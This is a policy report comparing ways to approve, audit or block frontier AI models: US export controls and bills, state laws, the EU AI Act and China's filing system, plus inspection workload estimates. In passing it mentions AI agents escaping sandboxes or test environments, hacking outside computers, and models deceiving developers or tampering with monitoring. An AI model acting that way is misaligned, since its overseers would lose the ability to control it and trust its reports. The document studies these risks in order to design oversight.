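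The government may also acquire a financial interest in the developers whose models it can hold back. The Center for AI Safety mentions reports that OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5% stake, under a proposal in which other developers would do the same. An official who held back a model could then reduce the value of the government's own investment.

The regulators of embryo research and drug trials also have plenty of discretion, but they exercise it within published limits. The FDA can halt a running trial as abruptly as Commerce halted Fable 5, but its grounds for doing so are set out in regulations, and the sponsor knows what it must fix. Anthropic had to learn what to fix by negotiating with several departments at once, and they didn't always agree. On 3 September, long after the export controls had ended, the Pentagon affirmed its own ban on Mythos, according to Semafor's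 *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

Even so, many of the critics want the government to have some power to stop a model. Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block a deployment that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Conner would consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

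Under the Atlantic Council's more detailed proposal, the government would publish the abilities that trigger a review and the severity that separates an ordinary bug from an emergency. Commerce could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. For a product already in public use, the finding would have to show broad, continuing harm and reach congressional committees within 48 hours. Such a restriction would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. In the case of Fable 5, a written finding would have helped by giving Anthropic a stated reason to appeal against. The 30-day limit would have made no difference because the model returned after 19 days.

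But requiring harm to be broad and already under way seems too strict. Regulators hold back a model with dangerous hacking skills in order to act before anyone uses them. A standard based on a serious and demonstrated risk would work better, and a court could still review it. Several bills would put some form of release approval into statute.

### Statute, courts and free speech

Commerce did not publish the legal basis for its June order. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under a 2018 Act. The bureau can send a company an "is informed" letter that immediately requires a licence for particular exports, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict access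 to an AI model.

The legal argument depends on what Anthropic was supposedly exporting. The weights are the clearest candidate, since they are the technology itself. But customers use Fable 5 over the internet and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would mostly affect the company's foreign employees, possibly including researchers needed to fix the problem. (Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country.)

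The government could instead argue that the model's answers are the export. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some hacking software is controlled, so they could plausibly cover dangerous answers. They would not obviously cover helping a foreign student with an essay. To justify banning all foreign access, Commerce would have to argue either that the safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, or that using a model remotely is itself an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote use, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

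No court reviewed any of this before Commerce lifted the controls. A challenge would have been difficult because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Anthropic could still have argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. OpenAI had even less to challenge because it had agreed to a request.

Free speech could become the strongest constitutional limit on model approvals. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and allow prompt review by a court. The government's handling of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 would fail almost every part of that test.

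Courts have not decided whether releasing a model counts as speech, so it is unclear whether the test applies. The closest precedent, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), also concerned export controls. A federal appeals panel ruled that licensing the export of encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on a mathematician's speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide again. A developer that publishes its model's weights could argue that it is in the mathematician's position. Anthropic's position was weaker because it was selling access to a service, and the government would have argued that the controls applied to a hacking tool, regardless of any ideas the tool expressed.

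The government's legal position would be much weaker if it used approvals to influence a model's opinions. Conner worries that officials could secretly demand changes to political content as a condition of release, and cites the president's earlier executive order against "woke AI". In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use their regulatory power to coerce private companies into suppressing views the officials dislike. A developer could rely on that case even if the demand were informal, but it would have to be willing to reveal the demand and sue the officials who would judge its next model.

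### Training stayed outside

Officials reviewed these models only when they were finished or nearly finished. Nobody approved the training runs that produced Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, and section 3 creates no check before training begins. A developer may consult the government about a model still in development, but the 30 days of access apply to a model that the company already plans to give to others. The June order affected internal use only by accident, through its ban on foreign employees. Anthropic kept the weights and could still train a successor.

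The review also dealt mainly with hacking, which is unusually easy to test. Testers can check whether an exploit works, and engineers can measure how often a classifier blocks a known jailbreak. That probably helped officials reach decisions within weeks. They would find it much harder to judge whether a model deceives its developer or how much it would help someone make a biological weapon. The order does not require its classified tests to cover either question.

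## What current laws and bills would authorise

The government reviews of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 relied on export controls, persuasion and an executive order that disclaims any licensing power. American state laws and the European Union's AI Act make developers publish and report information but don't require them to get permission, though the EU can also intervene afterwards. China generally expects a company to have its regulator's acceptance before it opens a chatbot to the public. Four American proposals would go further than any current American law. Three would let the government block a model, and the fourth would require permits for advanced development.

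### State laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, after the governor vetoed the stricter SB 1047. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators had moved from liability towards transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047.

SB 53 applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send California's emergency services office a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three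 months.

The office cannot refuse anything, but the law makes a company's own promises enforceable. If Marlow promised in its framework to run a particular test before release and then skipped it, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Marlow could weaken the promise beforehand, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature's version would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's amendments removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for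 the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

The state laws may not cover some of the incidents that have worried legislators most. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's and New York's definitions with those in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that circulated in Congress in June 2026. The federal draft would count some events as critical safety incidents even if nobody suffered actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. The state laws generally require such harm, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. California's law might therefore not require a developer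 to report an agent that broke into another company's computers but did little damage.

Definitions like these can take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed it, the definition of an incident that companies must report was still unsettled.

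### The EU's powers after release

The EU's AI Act sets duties for each general-purpose model that a company puts on the European market. The company must document the model, give information to companies that build on it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must notify the European Commission of such a model but need not wait for an answer.

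Companies can use a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer sends the European Commission a company-wide safety framework and a separate report on each model by the time that model goes on the market. The Commission reads these documents but does not approve the release.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would not retrieve weights that Marlow had already published.

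It is less clear whether these powers cover a model that a company is still testing, because the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*). Some lawyers argued that the research exemption covers such testing.

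The Commission has several possible replies, of varying strength:

- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that hacks a stranger's computer is certainly acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate exercise to gather data outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape is a poor fit.
- The Act's introductory text states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, and the Commission's guidelines apply those duties from pre-training onwards. This shows what the legislators wanted, but introductory text cannot override an exemption in the Act itself.
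- Under the Commission's broad definition, an updated model is the same model as the version already on sale. If an agent escaped while Marlow was testing an update, the Commission could argue that the model had been on the market all along. It could not say the same about a model from a new pre-training run.

The third reply looks the most promising, but new models are the most likely to surprise their developers. The dispute may soon have a test case. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

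### China's filing system

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The provider applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, the national internet regulator. Officials call this a filing, but it works as project approval because companies generally wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

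A 2024 technical standard shows what the company has to prove. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and other people's rights. Assessors put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer.

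These tests are unusually definite, which makes approval practical for hundreds of services. They would do little to show whether a model could escape from its developer or carry out a major cyberattack. The Interim Measures also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing anything.

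### Schiff's MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would prohibit developers from releasing an advanced model until they obtained approval. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent verification organisations would do the testing.

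Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (September 2026) that Congress had already failed by leaving social media companies to regulate themselves. He saw particular promise in placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring them across the industry. Such a law would at least stop a careless developer from gaining an advantage by staying out of a voluntary scheme.

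The bill was two days old on 5 December, but the main objections to the summer's reviews also apply to it. A statute could address much of Conner's worry about favouritism by making the criteria public and letting developers go to court. It could not remove OpenAI's objection, because delaying a release until it is approved also keeps the model from cyber defenders and others who would use it well.

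### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and then a discussion draft. They had not formally introduced the bill by 4 December, when Hashim and colleagues compared the main proposals and judged it the strongest.

The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before staff used them and again before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

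The most unusual provision would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into developing frontier models. It could also require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

If CAISI accepted a limit of twice the operations used in Marlow's last run, Marlow would know before starting its next run that it had to stay below 6 × 10^26 operations, and an inspector could check the total. But Marlow could still make a far more capable model by improving its methods. A limit on scores on a test of hacking ability would relate more directly to the danger, but Marlow might not discover that it had broken the limit until after training the model.

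The sponsors support the plan for somewhat different reasons. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs argues that companies are writing their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy wants developers to show that they have done the necessary work, but also wants them to have clear rules and wants the plan to leave room for states such as Utah. Under the outline, companies would get due process and states could adopt stronger protections.

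People who want weaker regulation could object to the draft's government standards, resident evaluators, liability and possible limits on growth. CSIS says the federal government worries that overregulation would discourage AI development. Hashim and colleagues, by contrast, complain that the draft would act too slowly. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to take effect.

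### The FRONTIER Act and its revision

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who writes on AI policy, thought that draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed but would do more harm than good because it overrode too many state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), he wanted Congress to fix the draft. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also warned that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers.

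In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned the discussion draft's part on frontier oversight into a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Four other members from both parties joined as sponsors. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the seven weeks between the draft and the bill as fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

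The July version relies mainly on supervising the company. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers subject to the bill's fuller duties would have to register with the Commerce Department and undergo an independent compliance audit every year. All frontier developers would have to publish a report before or when they deployed a new or substantially modified model, so they could publish the report and launch on the same day.

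PolicyRisk's *HR9925* explains that the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or limit a model's development, internal use or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final orders would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable. Biber and Ruhl call this approach "permitted until prohibited". The MONITOR Act would instead require the regulator's permission before a release.

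Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with outside verifiers and no binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block dangerous models. The July version would have stopped states from creating new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, whereas the revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision, although Trahan says they are still talking. If Republicans supported the July bill partly because it would replace a patchwork of state rules, they have less reason to vote for the revision.

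Supporters like the bill's flexibility. In statements collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued that any fixed set of rules would fall behind the technology and said he preferred competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor, who wanted companies to disclose incidents such as an AI system's escape from its test environment that week.

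Some safety groups wanted stronger rules. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), assesses the July bill. In September, ARI (2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory standards set by the government, independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Trahan's revision now meets the request on states but not the one for mandatory government standards. The SAFE draft comes much closer to meeting all three requests.

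Developers may have to hire auditors even if the bill fails. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced in October, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill (H.R. 10538 in the House) that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The bill would also pause advanced AI development and prohibit systems with certain "precursor" traits.

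Laboratories would need permits from the new department for advanced work that falls below the level of the ban. Its secretary could decide what counts as "advanced" and adjust the threshold as the technology changes. Wilkins reports that laboratories would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres, and that the worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

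The argument for the bill is that some systems would be too dangerous for any developer to build, however good its procedures. Approving a release would then come too late, and licensing a competent company would only determine who took the risk. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, wants Democrats to begin the new Congress with a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence.

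*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. The criticism is serious, because a ban must separate forbidden systems from ordinary ones, and a definition based on precursor traits could cover many current products. An adjustable threshold avoids fixing in law a number that soon becomes obsolete, but it gives one official great power over which companies need permission. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

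### What could pass

None of these American bills had become law by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won the November elections and will have the majority in the next Congress, which probably improves the prospects of the stronger proposals. However, Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats have not yet committed to the superintelligence bill.

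Some Republicans are also interested in blocking dangerous models. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the committee considering the July FRONTIER bill, supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have also been negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their plan would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophes, let the government block some releases, and let companies challenge its decisions in federal court. It would also override state laws. The senators had not published a text as of September, and a month later Hashim and Irwin thought a deal was still a long way off.

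### The laws and bills compared

The table compares these measures as they stood in early December 2026. "Refuse" includes stopping something that has already begun.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | What needs permission | When the main check happens | Who tests | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws in California and New York, and Illinois's SB 315 | Developers of the largest models | Nothing | Mostly at release, with continuing duties | Mainly the developer | Nobody |
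| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Nothing | Throughout the model's life, though the research exemption is disputed | The developer; the Commission may run its own tests | The Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| China's Interim Measures, in force | Providers of public generative services that could influence opinion | Each service, in practice | Before public launch | The company or an assessor, and officials | The internet regulator |
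| MONITOR Act, introduced 3 December | Developers of advanced models | Each release | Before release | Independent verifiers | The new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Frontier developers | No general permit, but models must meet government standards | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary |
| FRONTIER Act, July bill in committee | Frontier developers | Nothing; some must register | Yearly audit, and a report by each deployment | Independent auditors check compliance | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
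| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Frontier developers | No general permit | Through a new evaluation system | Independent verifiers | The government can block dangerous models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September | Laboratories doing "advanced" work | Advanced development; superintelligence is banned | Before development | The department has full access to infrastructure | The secretary of the new department |

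A law can require a model to be tested without giving anyone the power to block its release. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal under which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

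### Rules for companies that act on models

California's law combines features of both kinds of regulation. It selects large developers by revenue and requires them to keep a company-wide framework, but it also requires a public report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. Marlow would have to decide whether its powerful fifth update is a substantial modification. The July FRONTIER bill uses the same phrase and would raise the same question. Neither avoids the problem of defining a new model, although a mistake would delay a report, not the update.

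The superintelligence bill would give permits to laboratories, but whether a laboratory needed one would depend on how advanced its technology was. If the secretary lowered the threshold, a company might need a permit for a project already under way. The ban on building superintelligence would apply even to laboratories with permits.

The EU bases its rules on the model but ends up supervising the company. Marlow's large model would trigger the duties, which would last through all five updates. Marlow would have to keep one framework, protect its systems and report incidents, much as it would under an entity licence. It would have no licence for the Commission to revoke, but the Commission could stop it from selling a model in Europe.

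The SAFE draft also combines the two kinds of regulation. The Commerce Secretary would decide whether a model was safe to release, but the evaluators inside Marlow could follow the company's work from one project to the next and see how it handled problems. A limit on growth would apply to the company's development from one model to the next, which a review of a single release could not control. China's filing system combines the two on a smaller scale. The regulator accepts one service at a time but also looks at where the provider got its training data and how it handles complaints. A company that builds an application on a model the regulator has already accepted can usually register it through a simpler local process, much as British clinics can rely on the HFEA's list of approved diseases.

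These differences matter most when the danger appears during training. Suppose officials learned halfway through Marlow's four-month run that the model had escaped its sandbox. California could ask for a report only if the escape met its definition of an incident, and the EU would first have to argue that the research exemption did not apply. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not apply until Marlow wanted to release the model. Under the July FRONTIER bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the run at once by showing an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the superintelligence bill, Marlow would have needed a permit before starting the run if the secretary had classified the work as advanced.

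## How much inspection each regime needs

Most of these laws and bills rely on government staff or outside auditors to check what developers do. The number of people needed depends on whether they examine each run or the whole company, how closely they look, and how often the work changes.

### What an inspector examines

To check that Marlow was carrying out its four-month run as approved, an inspector would examine:

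- compute records, to see whether the number of operations matches the protocol
- the training plan, along with a log of every departure from it
- test results, repeating some of the tests in case Marlow reported only the best scores
- containment, by trying to reach an outside network from inside the sandbox and asking the duty officer to halt the run

An inspector checking Marlow's entity licence would look at:

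- the security of the weights and training systems, as well as of the product that customers use
- staffing, including whether the people named in the licence still do those jobs
- decision records, such as release checklists and minutes, to see whether managers followed their own procedures
- incident reports, comparing them with the logs and with what staff remember
- several runs of the inspector's choosing, including some that never led to a release

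Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer audits that cover the whole company. An auditor can assess a developer's best-known model correctly and still miss a riskier one, because developers also keep research models, customer-specific versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. They describe four levels of audit and give rough cost estimates for each.

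| Level of assurance | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Secret runs, and gaps between documents and practice |
| Moderate | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Secret runs, and problems in anything outside the sample |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
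| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

According to a January 2026 assessment, auditors could already do limited audits and would be ready for moderate ones by the middle of the year. The two higher levels of audit were not yet feasible.

An inspector's access to information matters as much as time. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), auditors need structural, procedural, operational and technical information, and can offer only limited assurance if their access falls below a minimum. An inspector who received Marlow's policies but not its logs could spend months at the company without learning whether anyone followed the policies.

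### Two workload formulas

The yearly work of approving projects is:

Project hours = N × (R + A × h)

N is the number of projects, R is the hours for an initial review, A is the number of amendments per project, and h is the hours for each amendment. For an entity licence, the yearly work is:

Entity hours = F × (S + U)

F is the number of firms, S is the hours of scheduled inspection per firm, and U is the hours of follow-up on problems and incidents.

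No regulator has run either regime for frontier AI, so this comparison uses assumed numbers. It assumes that an hour of an inspector's time costs $300, including computing and specialist help. At that rate, a limited audit in the middle of the price range takes 1,500 hours, which is the estimate used here for a project's initial review. A $1 million audit takes about 3,300 hours, which is the estimate for a year's scheduled inspection of a firm. The comparison also assumes 1,700 hours of follow-up per firm and five amendments per project, like Marlow's five updates, at 100 hours each. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, so the comparison assumes eight, with two projects each.

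Project approval then needs 16 × (1,500 + 5 × 100) = 32,000 hours a year, and entity licensing needs 8 × (3,300 + 1,700) = 40,000. If an inspector works 1,600 hours a year, project approval needs 20 inspectors and entity licensing needs 25. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Project hours | Entity hours | Which needs more |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| None | 32,000 | 40,000 | Entity licence |
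| 16 firms | 64,000 | 80,000 | Entity licence |
| Three projects per firm | 48,000 | 40,000 | Project approval |
| 3,300 hours for each initial review | 60,800 | 40,000 | Project approval |
| 52 amendments per project | 107,200 | 40,000 | Project approval |
| 20 hours for each amendment | 25,600 | 40,000 | Entity licence |
| 20 full-time supervisors per firm | 32,000 | 256,000 | Entity licence |

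Which regime needs more inspection hours depends on how much each firm does. The number of firms doesn't matter as long as each has the same number of projects, because adding firms raises both totals in the same proportion. With these assumptions, the two regimes need equal hours at 2.5 projects per firm, or at ten amendments per project.

The number of amendments is the variable most likely to reverse the ranking. Two projects per firm might become three or four, but amendments could rise from five to fifty if the regulator reviewed every post-training change. The number of projects also depends on the law. If Marlow needed approval before training, before internal use and before release, its one model would count as three projects and take 6,000 hours, compared with 5,000 for supervising the company. The later reviews would probably be shorter, though, because the reviewer would already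 know the model.

The largest uncertainty for entity licensing is how closely the regulator supervises each firm. The Federal Reserve approved a team of 20 for Silicon Valley Bank alone. If the regulator assigned 20 people to each developer, entity licensing would take eight times as many hours as project approval. Project approval would not take more hours than licensing until each project had 145 amendments.

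Under an entity licence, supervision also grows with the number of projects, though more slowly than under project approval. Brundage and colleagues recommend examining a company's governance once or twice a year, with extra reviews after events such as training runs, releases and incidents. If each project beyond the second added 500 hours of follow-up, a firm with ten projects would need 9,000 hours of inspection a year under an entity licence and 20,000 under project approval.

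### Why queues grow suddenly

A regulator with just enough staff for the average number of applications will still have a long queue. Applications arrive unevenly, and time that reviewers spend idle in a quiet month can't be used to review the applications that arrive in a busy one. The simplest mathematical model of a queue has one reviewer, who takes cases in order:

W = 1/(m − a)

W is the average time in years from application to decision, m is the number of applications the reviewer could handle in a year, and a is the number that arrive in a year. The formula assumes that applications arrive at random and that review times vary at random.

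Suppose the reviewer can handle 12 applications a year, so that an average review takes a month. If ten arrive each year, W is 1/(12 − 10), or six months. If eleven arrive, W is a year. One extra application adds six months to the average wait, even though the reviewer still has spare time. At twelve, the formula no longer applies because the queue tends to keep growing.

The jump occurs because a new applicant has to wait for all the applications already waiting or under review. On average there are a × W of these, which is five when ten applications arrive each year and eleven when eleven arrive.

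Real reviews would probably vary less in length than the formula assumes. If every review took exactly one month, the averages would fall to about three and a half months for ten applications and six and a half for eleven, which is still almost double. But competing developers tend to launch at about the same time, which makes queues longer. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 two days before OpenAI began releasing Astra.

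The 20 people who could handle 16 projects a year would have no spare capacity, so their queue would keep growing. To give decisions in two months on average, the regulator would need capacity for 22 projects a year, since 1/(22 − 16) is a sixth of a year. Handling 22 projects takes 44,000 hours, or between 27 and 28 people, which is more than the 25 who could supervise the firms. This calculation treats the team as one reviewer and each project with its amendments as one job.

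Supervisors need some spare capacity for emergencies too, but they can move a scheduled inspection to a quieter month, and the company can usually keep working in the meantime. With a hold point, where work must stop until the regulator approves the next step, companies would again have to wait their turn.

### How many models

The best evidence on caseloads comes from forecasts of how many models will pass each compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected the total computing power available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and used past patterns to divide that share among models of different sizes. Their median forecast was 24 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2026 and 81 (90% range 45 to 148) by the end of 2028.

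Those totals are cumulative, so a regulator's caseload for a year is roughly the difference between one year's total and the next. The table gives the year-to-year difference in the medians for the fixed thresholds, and the median yearly number for a threshold that moves with the largest model.

| Threshold | New in 2026 | New in 2027 | New in 2028 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^25 operations | 32 | 40 | 48 |
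| 10^26 operations | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| 10^27 operations | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| At least a tenth of the largest model's operations | 15 | 16 | 15 |

If each project takes 2,000 hours to inspect, a fixed threshold of 10^26 would require 34,000 hours of inspection in 2026 and 68,000 in 2028. The moving threshold would require about 30,000 hours in each of those years. The European Commission is reviewing its own threshold of 10^25, which by these forecasts would cover almost twice as many new models in 2026 as a threshold of 10^26.

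The research institute Epoch AI gives a similar forecast in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It expects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. By 2030 it expects more than 200.

Kumar and Manning tested their method by "forecasting" the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within their ranges. This is a weak test because they had fitted the method to data from those years. Later evidence is mixed. In mid-2025 Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 operations and another 22 that it thought were below the line but could not rule out, which fits the median forecast of 45 by the end of the year. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas Epoch AI had assumed in its forecast that the yearly number would keep growing.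 The number above a fixed threshold can still rise while total releases fall, because the computing behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

Outsiders also have to estimate the training compute of many models. When developers publish too little, Epoch AI infers it from a model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models whose compute was known. Epoch AI's summary of key findings still lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run, although developers have released much stronger models since. Some of those may have passed 10^27 operations without any public record.

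Both forecasts cover the whole world, so an American or European regulator would not have to review every model in them. But they omit much of what a regulator might want to review. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Under a law that required a new permit for each substantial update, the two would need separate permits. Neither forecast covers models that companies use only internally.

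### How many runs and firms

Most training never produces a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of three companies' research computing that went to the final runs behind released models, including post-training. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

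These figures are shares of spending. Final runs would account for a larger share of computing operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Three companies are also a small sample. Even so, a law that required approval only for final runs would leave most research spending unreviewed.

Extending approval to experiments could produce a very large caseload. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025 and divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between research and serving customers. Each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and developers achieve perhaps a quarter of that in training. Half of OpenAI's chips could therefore perform about 6.6 × 10^27 operations a year, enough for 66 runs of 10^26 operations each. OpenAI presumably does far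 fewer runs of that size, because most experiments are small. But if a company did 60 that each needed approval, the reviews would take 120,000 hours a year, which would require 75 inspectors for that company alone.

The number of firms is much smaller and probably more stable. Epoch AI's estimates cover five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Kumar and Manning expected more companies to join the frontier, but the *AI Index Report* found that the frontier was becoming more concentrated. Firms can become harder to inspect even if their number stays the same. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, and a team that could follow its work in 2023 would probably have been far too small by the end of 2025.

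Under an entity licence, inspectors can keep their workload manageable by sampling runs, but they will miss some breaches. Suppose a company does 60 large runs in a year and breaks its licence conditions in six of them. An inspector who examines five at random has about a 42% chance of picking at least one of the six, and would have to examine 19 to raise the chance above 90%. If only one run is dangerous, a random sample of five will miss it eleven times out of twelve. Inspectors can do better by choosing the largest or most unusual runs, if they know about them.

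When there are many training runs, licensing developers takes fewer inspection hours than approving each run, partly because inspectors leave most runs unexamined. That may be acceptable for checking whether a company keeps proper records, since the same bad habits will probably show up in several runs, but it is a poor way to find a single catastrophic project.

### What compute records could replace

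Some of this work could be done remotely. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) describes records that cloud companies already keep for billing and fraud detection, such as which type of chips each customer rents and for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. A regulator could use these records to check when Marlow's run began, whether its size was plausible and whether it stopped when ordered. Rules based on compute currently rely on developers' own figures.

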